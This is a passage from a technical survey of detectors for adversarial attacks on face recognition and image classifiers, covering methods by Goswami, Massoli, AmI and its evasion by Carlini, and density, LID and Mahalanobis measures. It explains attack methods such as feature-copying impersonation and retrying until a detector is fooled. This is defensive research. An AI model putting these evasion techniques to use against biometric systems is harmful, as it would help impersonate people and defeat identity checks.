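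The 2019 version added the $l_2$ form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the total squared change, and EAD, a close relative that also penalises the sum of the absolute changes. It also added a harder test using VGG-Face, in which Goswami and colleagues trained the detector on every type of alteration except one and then tested it on the one left out.

| Alteration left out of training | MEDS | PaSC | Better of the two rivals, MEDS | Better of the two rivals, PaSC |
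|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 56.1% | 50.6% | 38.9% | 34.4% |
| Universal perturbation | 53.4% | 63.2% | 41.3% | 47.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner ($l_2$) | 55.5% | 63.6% | 39.2% | 40.1% |
| EAD | 59.2% | 62.7% | 41.5% | 42.2% |
| The five visible distortions | 58.1% | 53.9% | 38.9% | 32.8% |

Goswami and colleagues concluded that their detector generalises better than its rivals to attacks it has never seen. It scored higher in every comparison, but its accuracy was only between 50.6% and 63.6%, and guessing gives 50%. Where the rivals scored below 50%, what they had learned from the other attacks made them wrong more often than right. Reversing every decision would have raised the better rival's accuracy to 67.2% on the visible distortions in PaSC, well above the detector's 53.9%, although nobody would know in advance to do this.

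The results for Carlini-Wagner and EAD are the most discouraging, because the two attacks work in almost the same way. On MEDS, the detector trained on EAD recognised Carlini-Wagner faces only slightly better than chance. Attacks evidently don't change the 20 distances in one common pattern that an SVM can learn from a few examples and apply to the rest. Each distance adds up the changes over a whole layer, which can hide how those changes are distributed across units, so two attacks that disturb quite different units can produce similar totals.

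Another of their experiments points to a difference between visible and nearly invisible changes. To repair recognition, Goswami and colleagues ranked the filters of each layer by how strongly they reacted to a distortion:

$$\varepsilon_{ij}=\sum_{k}\big\|\phi_{ij}(I_k)-\phi_{ij}(I'_k)\big\|$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the response of filter $j$ in layer $i$, $I_k$ is a distorted photograph and $I'_k$ is the same photograph without the distortion. They then switched off the most affected filters in the most affected layers, a step they call selective dropout, and smoothed the image with a median filter. For VGG-Face on PaSC, the visible distortions had lowered the share of genuine pairs accepted from 54.3% to 14.6%. The full repair raised it to 24.8%. Switching off filters without smoothing raised it to 21.0%, so some of the damage was in particular filters that recognition could do without.

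For DeepFool, however, the same repair raised the share of accepted pairs only from 28.6% to 28.8%. This may be because DeepFool acts through the filters that the network uses to tell people apart, which would fit Deb and colleagues' account of why an attack looks like a change of identity.

### Following a face through 16 layers

Massoli and colleagues replaced the average face with many reference points. They reasoned that an altered photograph's features might change from layer to layer in a different way from a genuine one's. For example, an altered picture of Anna that the network identifies as Maria might resemble other pictures of Anna in the early layers and move closer to Maria's in the late ones. A genuine picture of Maria should not resemble Anna's in the early layers.

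Their FR network was an SE-ResNet-50, trained on 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 data set. For the experiments they used the 500 people in VGGFace2's separate test part, with about 170,000 photographs. They built the detector's input in four steps:

1. They recorded the output of each of the network's 16 main blocks and averaged each channel over the image, which leaves one number per channel.
2. At each block, they computed a reference point for each of the 500 people. This was either the centroid, the average over that person's photographs, or the medoid, the output for the one photograph that lies closest overall to the person's others.
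3. For a new photograph, they measured the distance from its output $o_i$ at block $i$ to all 500 reference points $p_i^1,\dots,p_i^{500}$, using Euclidean distance or cosine similarity.
4. They put the 16 resulting lists together, which gives 16 × 500 = 8,000 numbers.

In symbols, the list for block $i$ is

$$e_i=\big(d(o_i,p_i^{1}),\ d(o_i,p_i^{2}),\ \dots,\ d(o_i,p_i^{500})\big)$$

Two kinds of network then classified the path. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 100 units took all 8,000 numbers at once. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is designed for sequences, processed the 16 lists in order, forwards and backwards.

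For each person, Massoli and colleagues set aside ten photographs as genuine examples and ten to attack, giving 5,000 genuine photographs and 5,000 adversarial ones for each version of each attack. The reference points came from the remaining photographs. They therefore trained and tested the detector on the same 500 people, a restriction that Deb and colleagues later criticised.

The attacks were the Basic Iterative Method, Carlini-Wagner and MI-FGSM. Like the Basic Iterative Method, MI-FGSM takes repeated gradient steps, but it carries over part of the direction from earlier steps. The next table gives the AUC for the medoid versions, with the targeted result before the untargeted one.

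| Detector | Basic Iterative Method | Carlini-Wagner | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, cosine similarity | 0.986 / 0.929 | 0.904 / 0.599 | 0.991 / 0.930 |
| LSTM, Euclidean distance | 0.977 / 0.878 | 0.871 / 0.615 | 0.986 / 0.889 |
| MLP, Euclidean distance | 0.964 / 0.885 | 0.793 / 0.559 | 0.979 / 0.882 |
| MLP, cosine similarity | 0.890 / 0.763 | 0.668 / 0.460 | 0.940 / 0.769 |

The first row is the best detector overall. Its AUC was between 0.90 and 0.99 for targeted attacks, and 0.93 for two of the three untargeted ones. Such scores would be very hard to explain if these features held only information about identity. But the detector reached only 0.60, not far above guessing, against untargeted Carlini-Wagner, the attack designed to keep the change smallest.

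Attack strength probably helped with the other two. Massoli and colleagues ran MI-FGSM with limits from 3% to 30% of the pixel range, or roughly 8 to 77 brightness levels out of 255. Later face tests by Wang and colleagues stopped at 5 levels. Massoli and colleagues give one AUC per attack across all the limits, so their scores don't show how well the detector handled the faintest versions.

The choice of classifier also mattered a great deal. With cosine similarity, the LSTM and the MLP received the same 8,000 numbers, but on targeted Carlini-Wagner faces the LSTM reached 0.904 and the MLP 0.668. The LSTM reads the layers in order, so its better result supports the idea that the route through the network matters as well as the individual distances.

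### Why untargeted attacks were harder to detect

A targeted attack may have to reach a person who looks nothing like the one in the photograph, whereas an untargeted attack usually ends at the nearest wrong identity. Massoli and colleagues suggest that their detector scores lower on untargeted attacks because it relies on distances, which hardly change over such a short move.

They support the explanation by measuring how far the altered faces lay from the centroid of the person the network identified them as. Faces from untargeted attacks were closer to that centroid, on average, than faces from targeted ones. Their features were therefore more like those of ordinary photographs of the wrong person, which leaves a detector that relies on distances from people's centroids with little evidence of an attack.

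Given this explanation, an AUC of 0.60 shows only that the path of distances was barely useful for detecting the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack. The full activations might still have contained evidence of it.

The same detector did far better outside face recognition. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, Massoli and colleagues reported a score of 98.4% for a mix of targeted and untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks. Ten classes of objects may lie farther apart than 500 faces, some of which look alike. If so, even an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10 has to move an image far enough to be detected. The difference in results is consistent with Deb and colleagues' warning about applying methods from object recognition to faces, although the two experiments also differed in network and image size.

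### Copying another face's features

The attacks so far aim at a wrong label, but a working FR system compares embeddings. An attack can push a photograph just across the boundary between two labels and still leave its embedding far from any real picture of the other person. Massoli and colleagues therefore also used the deep features attack, adapted from Sabour and colleagues, which copies the features of another face directly:

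$$I_\alpha=\arg\min_{I}\ \big\|\phi_k(I)-\phi_k(I_g)\big\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|I-I_s\|_\infty<\delta$$

$I_s$ is the photograph the attacker starts from, $I_g$ is the guide image whose features they want, and $\phi_k$ gives the network's features at layer $k$. No pixel may change by more than $\delta$, which Massoli and colleagues set to 5, 7 or 10 brightness levels.

They built the rest of the system as an operator would. Each of the 500 people had a template, the average embedding of several photographs, and the system named the person whose template was nearest. A targeted attack ran until the system named the person in the guide, and an untargeted attack ran until it named any wrong person. About 96% of the targeted attacks and 97% of the untargeted ones succeeded within 700 steps. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals.

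Massoli and colleagues also tested the altered faces in one-to-one verification. They set the similarity threshold at 0.448, where false accepts and false rejects are equally common. The table shows results before and after the attack for a limit of 10 levels.

| Attack | Pairs of different people that match | Pairs of the same person that fail to match |
|---|---|---|
| Copied features, targeted | 4.4% → 93.6% | 4.3% → 26.2% |
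| Copied features, untargeted | 19.8% → 81.1% | 4.1% → 12.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 50.5% → 34.9% | 4.0% → 17.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 8.0% → 9.3% | 4.0% → 6.2% |

Copying features was extremely effective for impersonation. The figure for targeted Carlini-Wagner is hard to interpret because half of those pairs of strangers already matched before the attack.

The starting figures for copied features fit the explanation of why untargeted attacks are hard to detect. Before the untargeted attack, 19.8% of the pairs already matched, compared with 4.4% before the targeted one. The untargeted attack turned people into others they already resembled.

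The attack was weak at obfuscation, since 87.5% of the photographs altered by an untargeted attack still matched another picture of the same person. The altered photographs had fooled the system that picks the closest match among 500 people, but most would not have stopped a passport check from recognising the person shown.

Massoli and colleagues then tested these faces on the detectors they had trained on the three label-based attacks. The training data for those detectors included no faces with copied features. The AUCs below are again for a limit of 10 levels.

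| Detector | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, Euclidean distance | 0.980 | 0.467 |
| LSTM, cosine similarity | 0.978 | 0.573 |
| LSTM, Euclidean distance | 0.972 | 0.700 |
| MLP, cosine similarity | 0.915 | 0.609 |

Massoli and colleagues summarise their results as 0.98 for targeted attacks and 0.70 for untargeted ones, but these numbers come from different detectors. The detector that scored 0.980 on targeted attacks did slightly worse than guessing on untargeted ones. The best compromise was the LSTM with Euclidean distance, which scored 0.972 on targeted attacks and 0.700 on untargeted ones. The journal version reports only this detector.

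The targeted result is still the strongest evidence for the view from these experiments. Detectors trained on attacks on labels recognised an attack on embeddings that kept every pixel within 10 levels of its original value. Massoli and colleagues infer that adversarial faces "share some common behaviours in the inner layers" whatever the attacker's aim, and that this could make a general detector possible. The inference goes well beyond the attacks they tried, which all use gradients to search for a small change in pixel values. The results therefore give no reason to expect the same behaviour from learned attacks, such as GFLM, which warps the face.

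Goswami's detector, which used 20 layer distances, scored close to chance on every attack left out of its training. Massoli's detector, which used 8,000 distances to people, did very well on unseen attacks that copied features, but only when they were targeted. Its richer description of the features may partly explain the difference. However, the two studies also left out different attacks, and Massoli and colleagues tested only people whose reference points the detector already had.

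### Later detectors

*LiBRe* (2021) is the clearest later success with FR features. It compares 20 copies of a network's last block, and it detected gradient-based attacks almost perfectly. It needs no reference points for particular people, but it fine-tunes the FR network. The detectors of Goswami and Massoli don't change the network, so an operator can add them to a system already in use.

*VeriFace* (Sayed, Kilany and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to belong to the same group. It aimed to stop FGSM, PGD and AdvFaces attacks, and reported 100% accuracy on LFW. The researchers trained the detector on CASIA-WebFace, using two genuine photographs and two to attack for each of 10,575 people, and tested it on 3,000 genuine and 3,000 adversarial pairs. This answers the objection about a fixed set of people.

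However, the result probably has nothing to do with FR features. Sayed and colleagues write in one passage that the detector takes the face verification model's feature maps as input, but the architecture they then describe takes the face image itself. It consists of MobileNet, a small general-purpose image network fine-tuned to separate genuine from adversarial faces, followed by an MLP. If the second description is right, *VeriFace* is a pixel detector, and its perfect score is consistent with the high scores of pixel detectors in FaceGuard's tests.

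Other designers have avoided using the FR network. Wang and colleagues consider it an advantage that their pixel detector needs no knowledge of the network under attack. A detector built on features has to be fitted to one network, so an operator who replaces that network has to collect new averages or reference points and retrain the detector.

For their competition, Tremoço and colleagues crafted the gradient-based attacks on a public ArcFace network to fool other networks that the attacker could not inspect. A detector that uses the features of its own FR network would then have to detect an attack computed on a different one. In their face experiments, Massoli and colleagues always computed the attack on the network whose features the detector used, so their AUCs do not cover that case.

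## Comparing attribute neurons with the identity decision

Goswami's and Massoli's detectors both learned from examples of attacks. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) wanted to avoid this because a defender may not know which attacks to expect. Their detector, AmI, presented in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, never trains on adversarial faces. It runs a photograph through the FR network and a modified copy of it, and flags the photograph if the two identify different people.

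Tao and colleagues based AmI on the assumption that an FR network recognises a genuine photograph mainly from attributes that people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In their example, VGG-Face identifies a faintly altered photograph of the actress Isla Fisher as the actor A.J. Buckley, although her features look unchanged. They inferred that the attack works through other neurons, which respond to patterns that people don't perceive. If so, strengthening the attribute neurons and weakening the rest should preserve the network's decision on a genuine photograph but change its decision on an adversarial one.

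The inference has a gap because a neuron that responds to noses may also respond to a faint pattern of pixels laid over Fisher's nose, even though the nose looks the same to a person.

### Finding the attribute neurons

Tao and colleagues call a neuron that tracks an attribute an attribute witness. They looked for witnesses of the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth, using ten photographs on which a program had outlined the parts of the face and people had labelled them. For the nose, the search had two tests:

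1. **Swap the nose.** They pasted other people's noses onto the face and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. A neuron passed if it changed by more than the median for its layer.
2. **Keep the nose.** They pasted the original nose onto other people's faces. A neuron passed if it changed by no more than the median.

A witness had to pass both. With $\Delta_j$ as the change in neuron $j$, the witnesses in one layer are

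$$\{j:\Delta_j^{\text{swap}}>\text{median}\}\cap\{j:\Delta_j^{\text{keep}}\le\text{median}\}$$

By definition, about half of the neurons in a layer pass each test. If the tests were unrelated, about a quarter would pass both on any one photograph, but far fewer did. After a majority vote over the ten photographs, Tao and colleagues found at most 306 witnesses among 13,888 neurons, or about 2%. Neurons that react strongly to one change in a face probably react strongly to most changes, so few of them pass the second test.

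About two thirds of the witnesses were in five neighbouring layers just past the middle of the network. The last two layers had four witnesses among their 8,192 neurons. Some neurons were witnesses for more than one attribute. One neuron in the first layer was a witness for both eyes, the nose and the mouth.

To check the selection, Tao and colleagues trained a probe on the witnesses' activations to predict whether a photograph showed a given attribute. They trained another on fc7, a late layer that other researchers use as a description of the face. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions; guessing would give 50%.

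| Features | Test photographs | Left eye | Right eye | Nose | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | VGG Face data set | 94.0 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| fc7 | VGG Face data set | 83.0 | 83.0 | 95.5 | 85.5 |
| Witnesses | LFW | 87.0 | 84.5 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| fc7 | LFW | 82.5 | 83.5 | 91.5 | 93.5 |

VGG-Face therefore held information about attributes as well as identity, some of it even in fc7, where the search had found almost no witnesses. However, the probe only had to detect whether a nose was present, whereas recognising a person depends on what the nose looks like. Shape may be much harder to detect. In *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, Diniz and Schwartz (2021) used single neurons in another FR network to predict eyeglasses or a hat with 96% accuracy, but a pointy nose with only 65%.

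### Modifying the network

AmI weakens a non-witness neuron if its activation $v$ is above the average for witnesses in the same layer:

$$v'=e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\,v$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations. It strengthens every witness:

$$v'=\epsilon v+\Big(1-e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big)v$$

Tao and colleagues used 100 genuine photographs to choose $\alpha = 100$, $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\beta = 60$. These settings change activations mildly. A non-witness two standard deviations above the mean loses 2% of its activation, and a witness two standard deviations above the minimum gains 18%.

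In the pooling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network, AmI also crops the edges of the non-witness neurons' activation maps and stretches the rest back to full size. For instance, it trims two values from each side of a 28 by 28 map, leaving 24 by 24, and then enlarges the result to 28 by 28.

### Results on seven attacks

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial faces for each attack setting. Five of the seven attacks were targeted: a visible patch, a pair of patterned glasses, and three versions of Carlini-Wagner, each of which keeps a different measure of the change small. Each targeted attack had two settings, one aiming at the first name on the network's list and one at the name after the correct one. The untargeted attacks were FGSM and the Basic Iterative Method.

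The table compares AmI with feature squeezing, which also looks for a change in the network's answer but alters the photograph instead of the network. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colour levels in the photograph, smooths it and checks whether the network still gives the same name. The table shows the percentage of photographs each method flagged, with a slash separating the two settings of the targeted attacks.

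| Photographs | AmI | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97 / 98 | 77 / 71 |
| Glasses | 85 / 85 | 73 / 58 |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels changed | 91 / 95 | 68 / 65 |
| Carlini-Wagner, small total squared change | 99 / 99 | 60 / 50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, small change to any pixel | 97 / 100 | 42 / 37 |
| FGSM | 91 | 36 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 90 | 20 |
| **Mean over attacks** | **94** | **55** |
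| Genuine photographs | 9.91 | 23.32 |

AmI detected a larger share of the adversarial faces from every attack than feature squeezing did. It also wrongly flagged 8.97% of 1,000 genuine photographs from CelebA, while feature squeezing flagged 28.43%. AmI's false-positive rate was still about 30 times the 0.3% that Deb and colleagues later reported for FaceGuard on LFW.

NeurIPS accepted *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018) as a spotlight paper, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions. One reviewer asked how the results would change with other sets of attributes. Another asked why strengthening the witness neurons without weakening the others hardly worked against patches and glasses. None of the three reviewers asked for an attack aimed at AmI itself.

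### Carlini's reply

Four months after the paper appeared, Nicholas Carlini, co-inventor of the Carlini-Wagner attack, showed how to evade AmI in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019). He tested untargeted attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. He computed them on the original VGG-Face alone and tried again whenever AmI flagged the result. He eventually succeeded on every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts. By this count, AmI's detection rate was 0%, lower than the rate at which it flags genuine faces.

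The 0% and the 94% measure different things. Tao and colleagues counted how many altered faces AmI flagged, while Carlini counted how many photographs had at least one altered version that AmI missed. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would mean that about one in 37 got through and AmI flagged the other 97%. Carlini's count is the right one for an attacker who has a copy of both networks and can discard failed attempts in private. An attacker who had to submit every attempt to a live system would set off many alarms before one succeeded.

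Carlini's result does not cover impersonation, in which both networks must give the same chosen name. Most of the 2018 tests were impersonation attacks. He also did not design an attack specifically for AmI, though he expected such an attack to be far more efficient.

Carlini reports only one reply from Tao and colleagues, about the size of the attack. He had complained that their paper didn't say how large a change AmI should withstand or what the attacker was assumed to know. They told him they had intended a limit of 0.01, which he notes is about a third of the limit in most earlier work. His attacks stayed within that limit, so their claim still fails.

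### An attempt to repeat the results

In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) reran the original code on the original data. With $\beta$ at its stated value of 60, they got much lower detection rates than the published ones. They then searched for the $\beta$ that would reproduce each published figure.

| Attack | Published rate | Rate with $\beta=60$ | $\beta$ that gives the published rate |
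|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first name | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next name | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first name | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next name | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic Iterative Method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. The witness that gained 18% at the stated setting would gain 37% with $\beta$ at 8. Ma and Ye conclude that the high published rates came from adjusting $\beta$. Their search can't prove this, because detection rises as $\beta$ falls, so some value will match almost any published rate. But the stated setting did not reproduce the stated results. An operator who doesn't know which attack is coming also can't choose a different $\beta$ for each one.

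Ma and Ye also used Carlini's code to make 6,705 altered faces. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 that fooled VGG-Face, including examples it had missed at 60. They take this as evidence that Carlini's result depended on the default setting. However, AmI also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 altered faces that VGG-Face still identified correctly. The modified network identified only 437 of the 6,705 faces correctly. A network that is nearly always wrong will give a different answer from the original on almost any photograph, so flagging every attack at this setting doesn't show that AmI can distinguish attacks from other photographs.

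### Whether the choice of neurons mattered

Carlini tested the complete detector and never varied which neurons it used, so he did not find out whether choosing interpretable ones made a difference. The best evidence comes from Tao and colleagues' own ablations. Each version below changes one part of AmI, and each detection rate is the mean over the same twelve attack settings.

| Version | Adversarial faces flagged | Genuine faces flagged |
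|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 93.9% | 9.91% |
| Strengthens witnesses only | 57.8% | 2.33% |
| Weakens other neurons only | 89.3% | 7.87% |
| Selects neurons by the swap test only | 94.7% | 20.41% |
| Selects neurons by the keep test only | 90.4% | 30.61% |
| Leaves out left-eye witnesses | 91.5% | 18.37% |
| Leaves out right-eye witnesses | 90.2% | 18.08% |
| Leaves out nose witnesses | 93.3% | 27.41% |
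| Leaves out mouth witnesses | 90.6% | 20.99% |

Changing which neurons were selected hardly affected attack detection, but it roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms. Without the nose witnesses, for example, AmI caught almost as many attacks but flagged 27% of genuine faces. Tao and colleagues interpret the steady detection rates as a sign of robustness. The false alarms are more informative, because they suggest that the witnesses help the network identify genuine faces correctly. That supports the first half of the premise, that recognition draws on visible attributes.

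The second half of the claim, that attacks work through other neurons, has little support. AmI changed most adversarial decisions no matter which attribute it left out. A simpler explanation is that many attacks stop soon after the network gives a wrong name, so almost any disturbance of the network can change the answer again. This would also explain why strengthening the witnesses alone caught 76% to 100% of Carlini-Wagner faces but only 8% to 19% of faces with patches or glasses, since the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps its changes small.

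The weakening formula may not have been the disturbance that contributed most to detection either. The weakening-only version also crops and stretches the neurons' activation maps, and no ablation separates the two effects. None of these versions replaces the witnesses with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, which would be the most direct test of whether interpretability helped.

AmI's record is also weak evidence about Deb and colleagues' claim that FR features hold little information for detecting attacks, because AmI compares two predicted identities and does not check the activations for traces of the attack. An attack that leaves the two identities matching could still have changed the witnesses in a way that a probe would detect. Tao and colleagues trained the probes in their 2018 paper to predict eyes, noses and mouths, not to tell genuine faces from adversarial ones.

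## Detectors built on the hidden layers of other classifiers

Researchers have also looked for traces of attacks in the hidden layers of ordinary image classifiers, and have mostly found them. Much of this work dates from 2017 and 2018. These classifiers have a fixed list of classes, so a detector can compare a new image with known examples of the predicted class.

Many of these detectors share an idea that Massoli and colleagues applied to faces. An altered picture starts near its true class and ends near the wrong one, so its path through the network is unusual. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) explained in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* that if a network calls an altered picture of a panda a school bus, the pixels still show a panda but the last layer places the picture among the buses, so some layer must have moved it.

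A detector may still miss an adversarial picture's move from one class to another between layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours and hardly group pictures by class, so a genuine picture of a bus may also be close to pictures of pandas in those layers.

### A small detector attached to one layer

The most direct approach is to train a second network on the classifier's activations. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, first trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10. They then made an adversarial version of every training picture, froze the classifier and attached a small convolutional network to one of its layers. This detector outputs a probability $p$ that the input is adversarial. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss

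$$L=-\big[t\log p+(1-t)\log(1-p)\big]$$

where $t$ is 1 for an adversarial picture and 0 for a genuine one. If the detector gives an adversarial picture a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If it gives 0.1, the loss is 2.3.

Metzen and colleagues' detector works on whole activation maps rather than a short list of distances, so their experiment comes close to the direct test that Deb and colleagues did not run for faces. They tested it on equal numbers of genuine and altered pictures, with changes that people could not see. The detector's accuracy was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%. These attacks did not take the detector into account, and its accuracy fell close to chance against an attacker who did.

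The group repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with a different classifier, VGG16. Accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except the weakest version of an iterative attack that limits the total squared change, where the detector did no better than guessing. But a detector trained on the same attack at three times the strength recognised the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the activations did contain a trace of the weak attack that the first detector had not learned to find. FaceGuard's pixel detector failed in a similar way when Deb and colleagues trained it on a finished generator.

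Detectors did not always recognise attacks they had not seen in training. On ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM scored between 61% and 89% across five attacks, while one trained on a version of DeepFool scored between 81% and 91% on the same five. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on other attacks. Metzen and colleagues concluded that attacks change pictures in a fairly regular way, since a small network could not otherwise learn to recognise changes to pictures it had never seen. How well a detector trained on one attack recognises another then depends on whether the two attacks make similar changes.

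*Non-Intrusive Detection of Adversarial Deep Learning Attacks via Observer Networks* (2020) extended the design by attaching a separate detector to every hidden layer and combining their outputs. Average accuracy over four attacks was 92.74% on one data set and 90.53% on another.

### Density in the last hidden layer

A trained detector depends on its examples of attacks. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, looked for a measure that would not depend so heavily on them. They assumed that genuine pictures fill only a thin region of the space of possible pictures and that an attack pushes a picture out of it. For a picture $x$ that the network assigns to class $t$, they measured how crowded its surroundings are with genuine training pictures of that class:

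$$\hat K(x,X_t)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training pictures in class $t$, $\phi$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training picture's contribution falls with distance. A training picture at the same point as the test picture adds 1 to the sum, one at a distance of $\sigma$ adds 0.37, and one at $3\sigma$ adds about 0.0001. A low sum means the test picture lies far from the training pictures in the class the network assigned it to.

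Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through the steps of the Basic Iterative Method. The density for the correct digit fell and the density for the wrong digit rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the network's classification changed. The altered digits moved towards the wrong class, as the shared idea predicts.

A picture can also end up very close to the wrong class, where density does not help detect it, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each picture through the network 50 times, switched off a random half of certain units each time, and recorded how much the outputs varied. A simple classifier then combined density and uncertainty.

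They counted ordinary pictures and pictures with random noise as genuine, and matched the amount of noise to the size of each attack's changes. A detector that reacted to any disturbance would have failed this test. The combined detector reached an AUC of 0.926 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.902 on SVHN (house numbers), and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

Uncertainty was an unreliable sign. When the Basic Iterative Method stopped at the first wrong answer, 83.4% of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures had higher uncertainty than their originals. When it continued for a fixed number of steps, only 4.0% did, because it had moved the pictures far beyond the decision boundary into a region where the network's uncertainty was very low. Density was more reliable in the longer attack, falling for 98.8% of the pictures, compared with 76.4% in the shorter one.

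### The number of dimensions around a picture

Density depends on how many neighbours a picture has nearby. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, argued that the spacing of those neighbours is more informative. In their example, a normal point and an adversarial point had equal density and equal average distance to their neighbours, but their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) differed, at about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

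LID estimates how many dimensions the data around a point seem to fill. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many points, and in a solid, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. The more dimensions there are, the more of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. The estimate uses the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\text{LID}}(x)=-\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\Big)^{-1}$$

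Suppose a picture's four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The logarithms of these distances, each divided by the largest, are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, and the LID is 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.12 and the LID is 8.5. Four neighbours are far too few for a stable estimate. Ma and colleagues used 20 or 30.

They expected attacks to raise LID. Genuine pictures vary in relatively few ways, but an attack can change every pixel independently and so move a picture in directions in which genuine pictures don't vary. The attacked picture's neighbours then come from several different groups of genuine pictures, which together span more dimensions than any one group does.

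For each picture, the detector computed one LID value per layer from the picture's neighbours in a random batch of 100 genuine pictures. A logistic regression then classified the picture using a weighted sum of these values. The table gives AUCs on CIFAR-10, again with noisy pictures among the genuine ones. For the detectors in the last two rows, FGSM was the only attack used in training.

| Measure | FGSM | Basic Iterative, short | Basic Iterative, long | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
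|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LID | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Uncertainty, FGSM training only | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LID, FGSM training only | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

JSMA is an attack that changes a few influential pixels by a large amount. LID did at least as well as the other measures on every attack, and its performance dropped little when it was trained only on FGSM. The uncertainty measure's score fell from 0.97 to 0.03 on the long attack. It still separated the two groups equally well, but in the wrong direction, because FGSM raises uncertainty and the long attack lowers it.

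Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) reported less favourable results in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*. They found LID ineffective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had computed the pictures on a different network. This matters in practice because black-box attackers often work on a substitute network. Lu and colleagues also reported problems when they varied the network's confidence in its wrong answer, whereas Ma and colleagues had kept the attacks at their default settings.

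### Mahalanobis distance to the class averages

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far a picture's features lie from the average for each class, taking into account how genuine pictures vary. They computed a mean $\hat\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for all the classes together:

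$$\hat\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

$f(x)$ is the list of features at one layer, $N_c$ is the number of training pictures in the class and $N$ is the total. The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and which features rise and fall together. The score of a new picture is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

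$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

Consider a network with just two features. Cats average (0, 0) and dogs average (10, 10). Within each class, both features have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so a picture that is high on one is usually high on the other. For a picture that lies $(a,b)$ from a class average, the squared distance works out as

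$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}a\\b\end{pmatrix}=\frac{a^2+b^2-1.6\,ab}{0.36}$$

Picture P has features (2, 2) and picture Q has features (2, −2). Both lie 2.83 from the cat average in ordinary distance.

| Picture | Squared distance to cats | Squared distance to dogs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (2, 2) | (4 + 4 − 6.4) / 0.36 = 4.4 | (64 + 64 − 102.4) / 0.36 = 71.1 | −4.4 |
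| Q (2, −2) | (4 + 4 + 6.4) / 0.36 = 40 | (64 + 144 − 153.6) / 0.36 = 151.1 | −40 |

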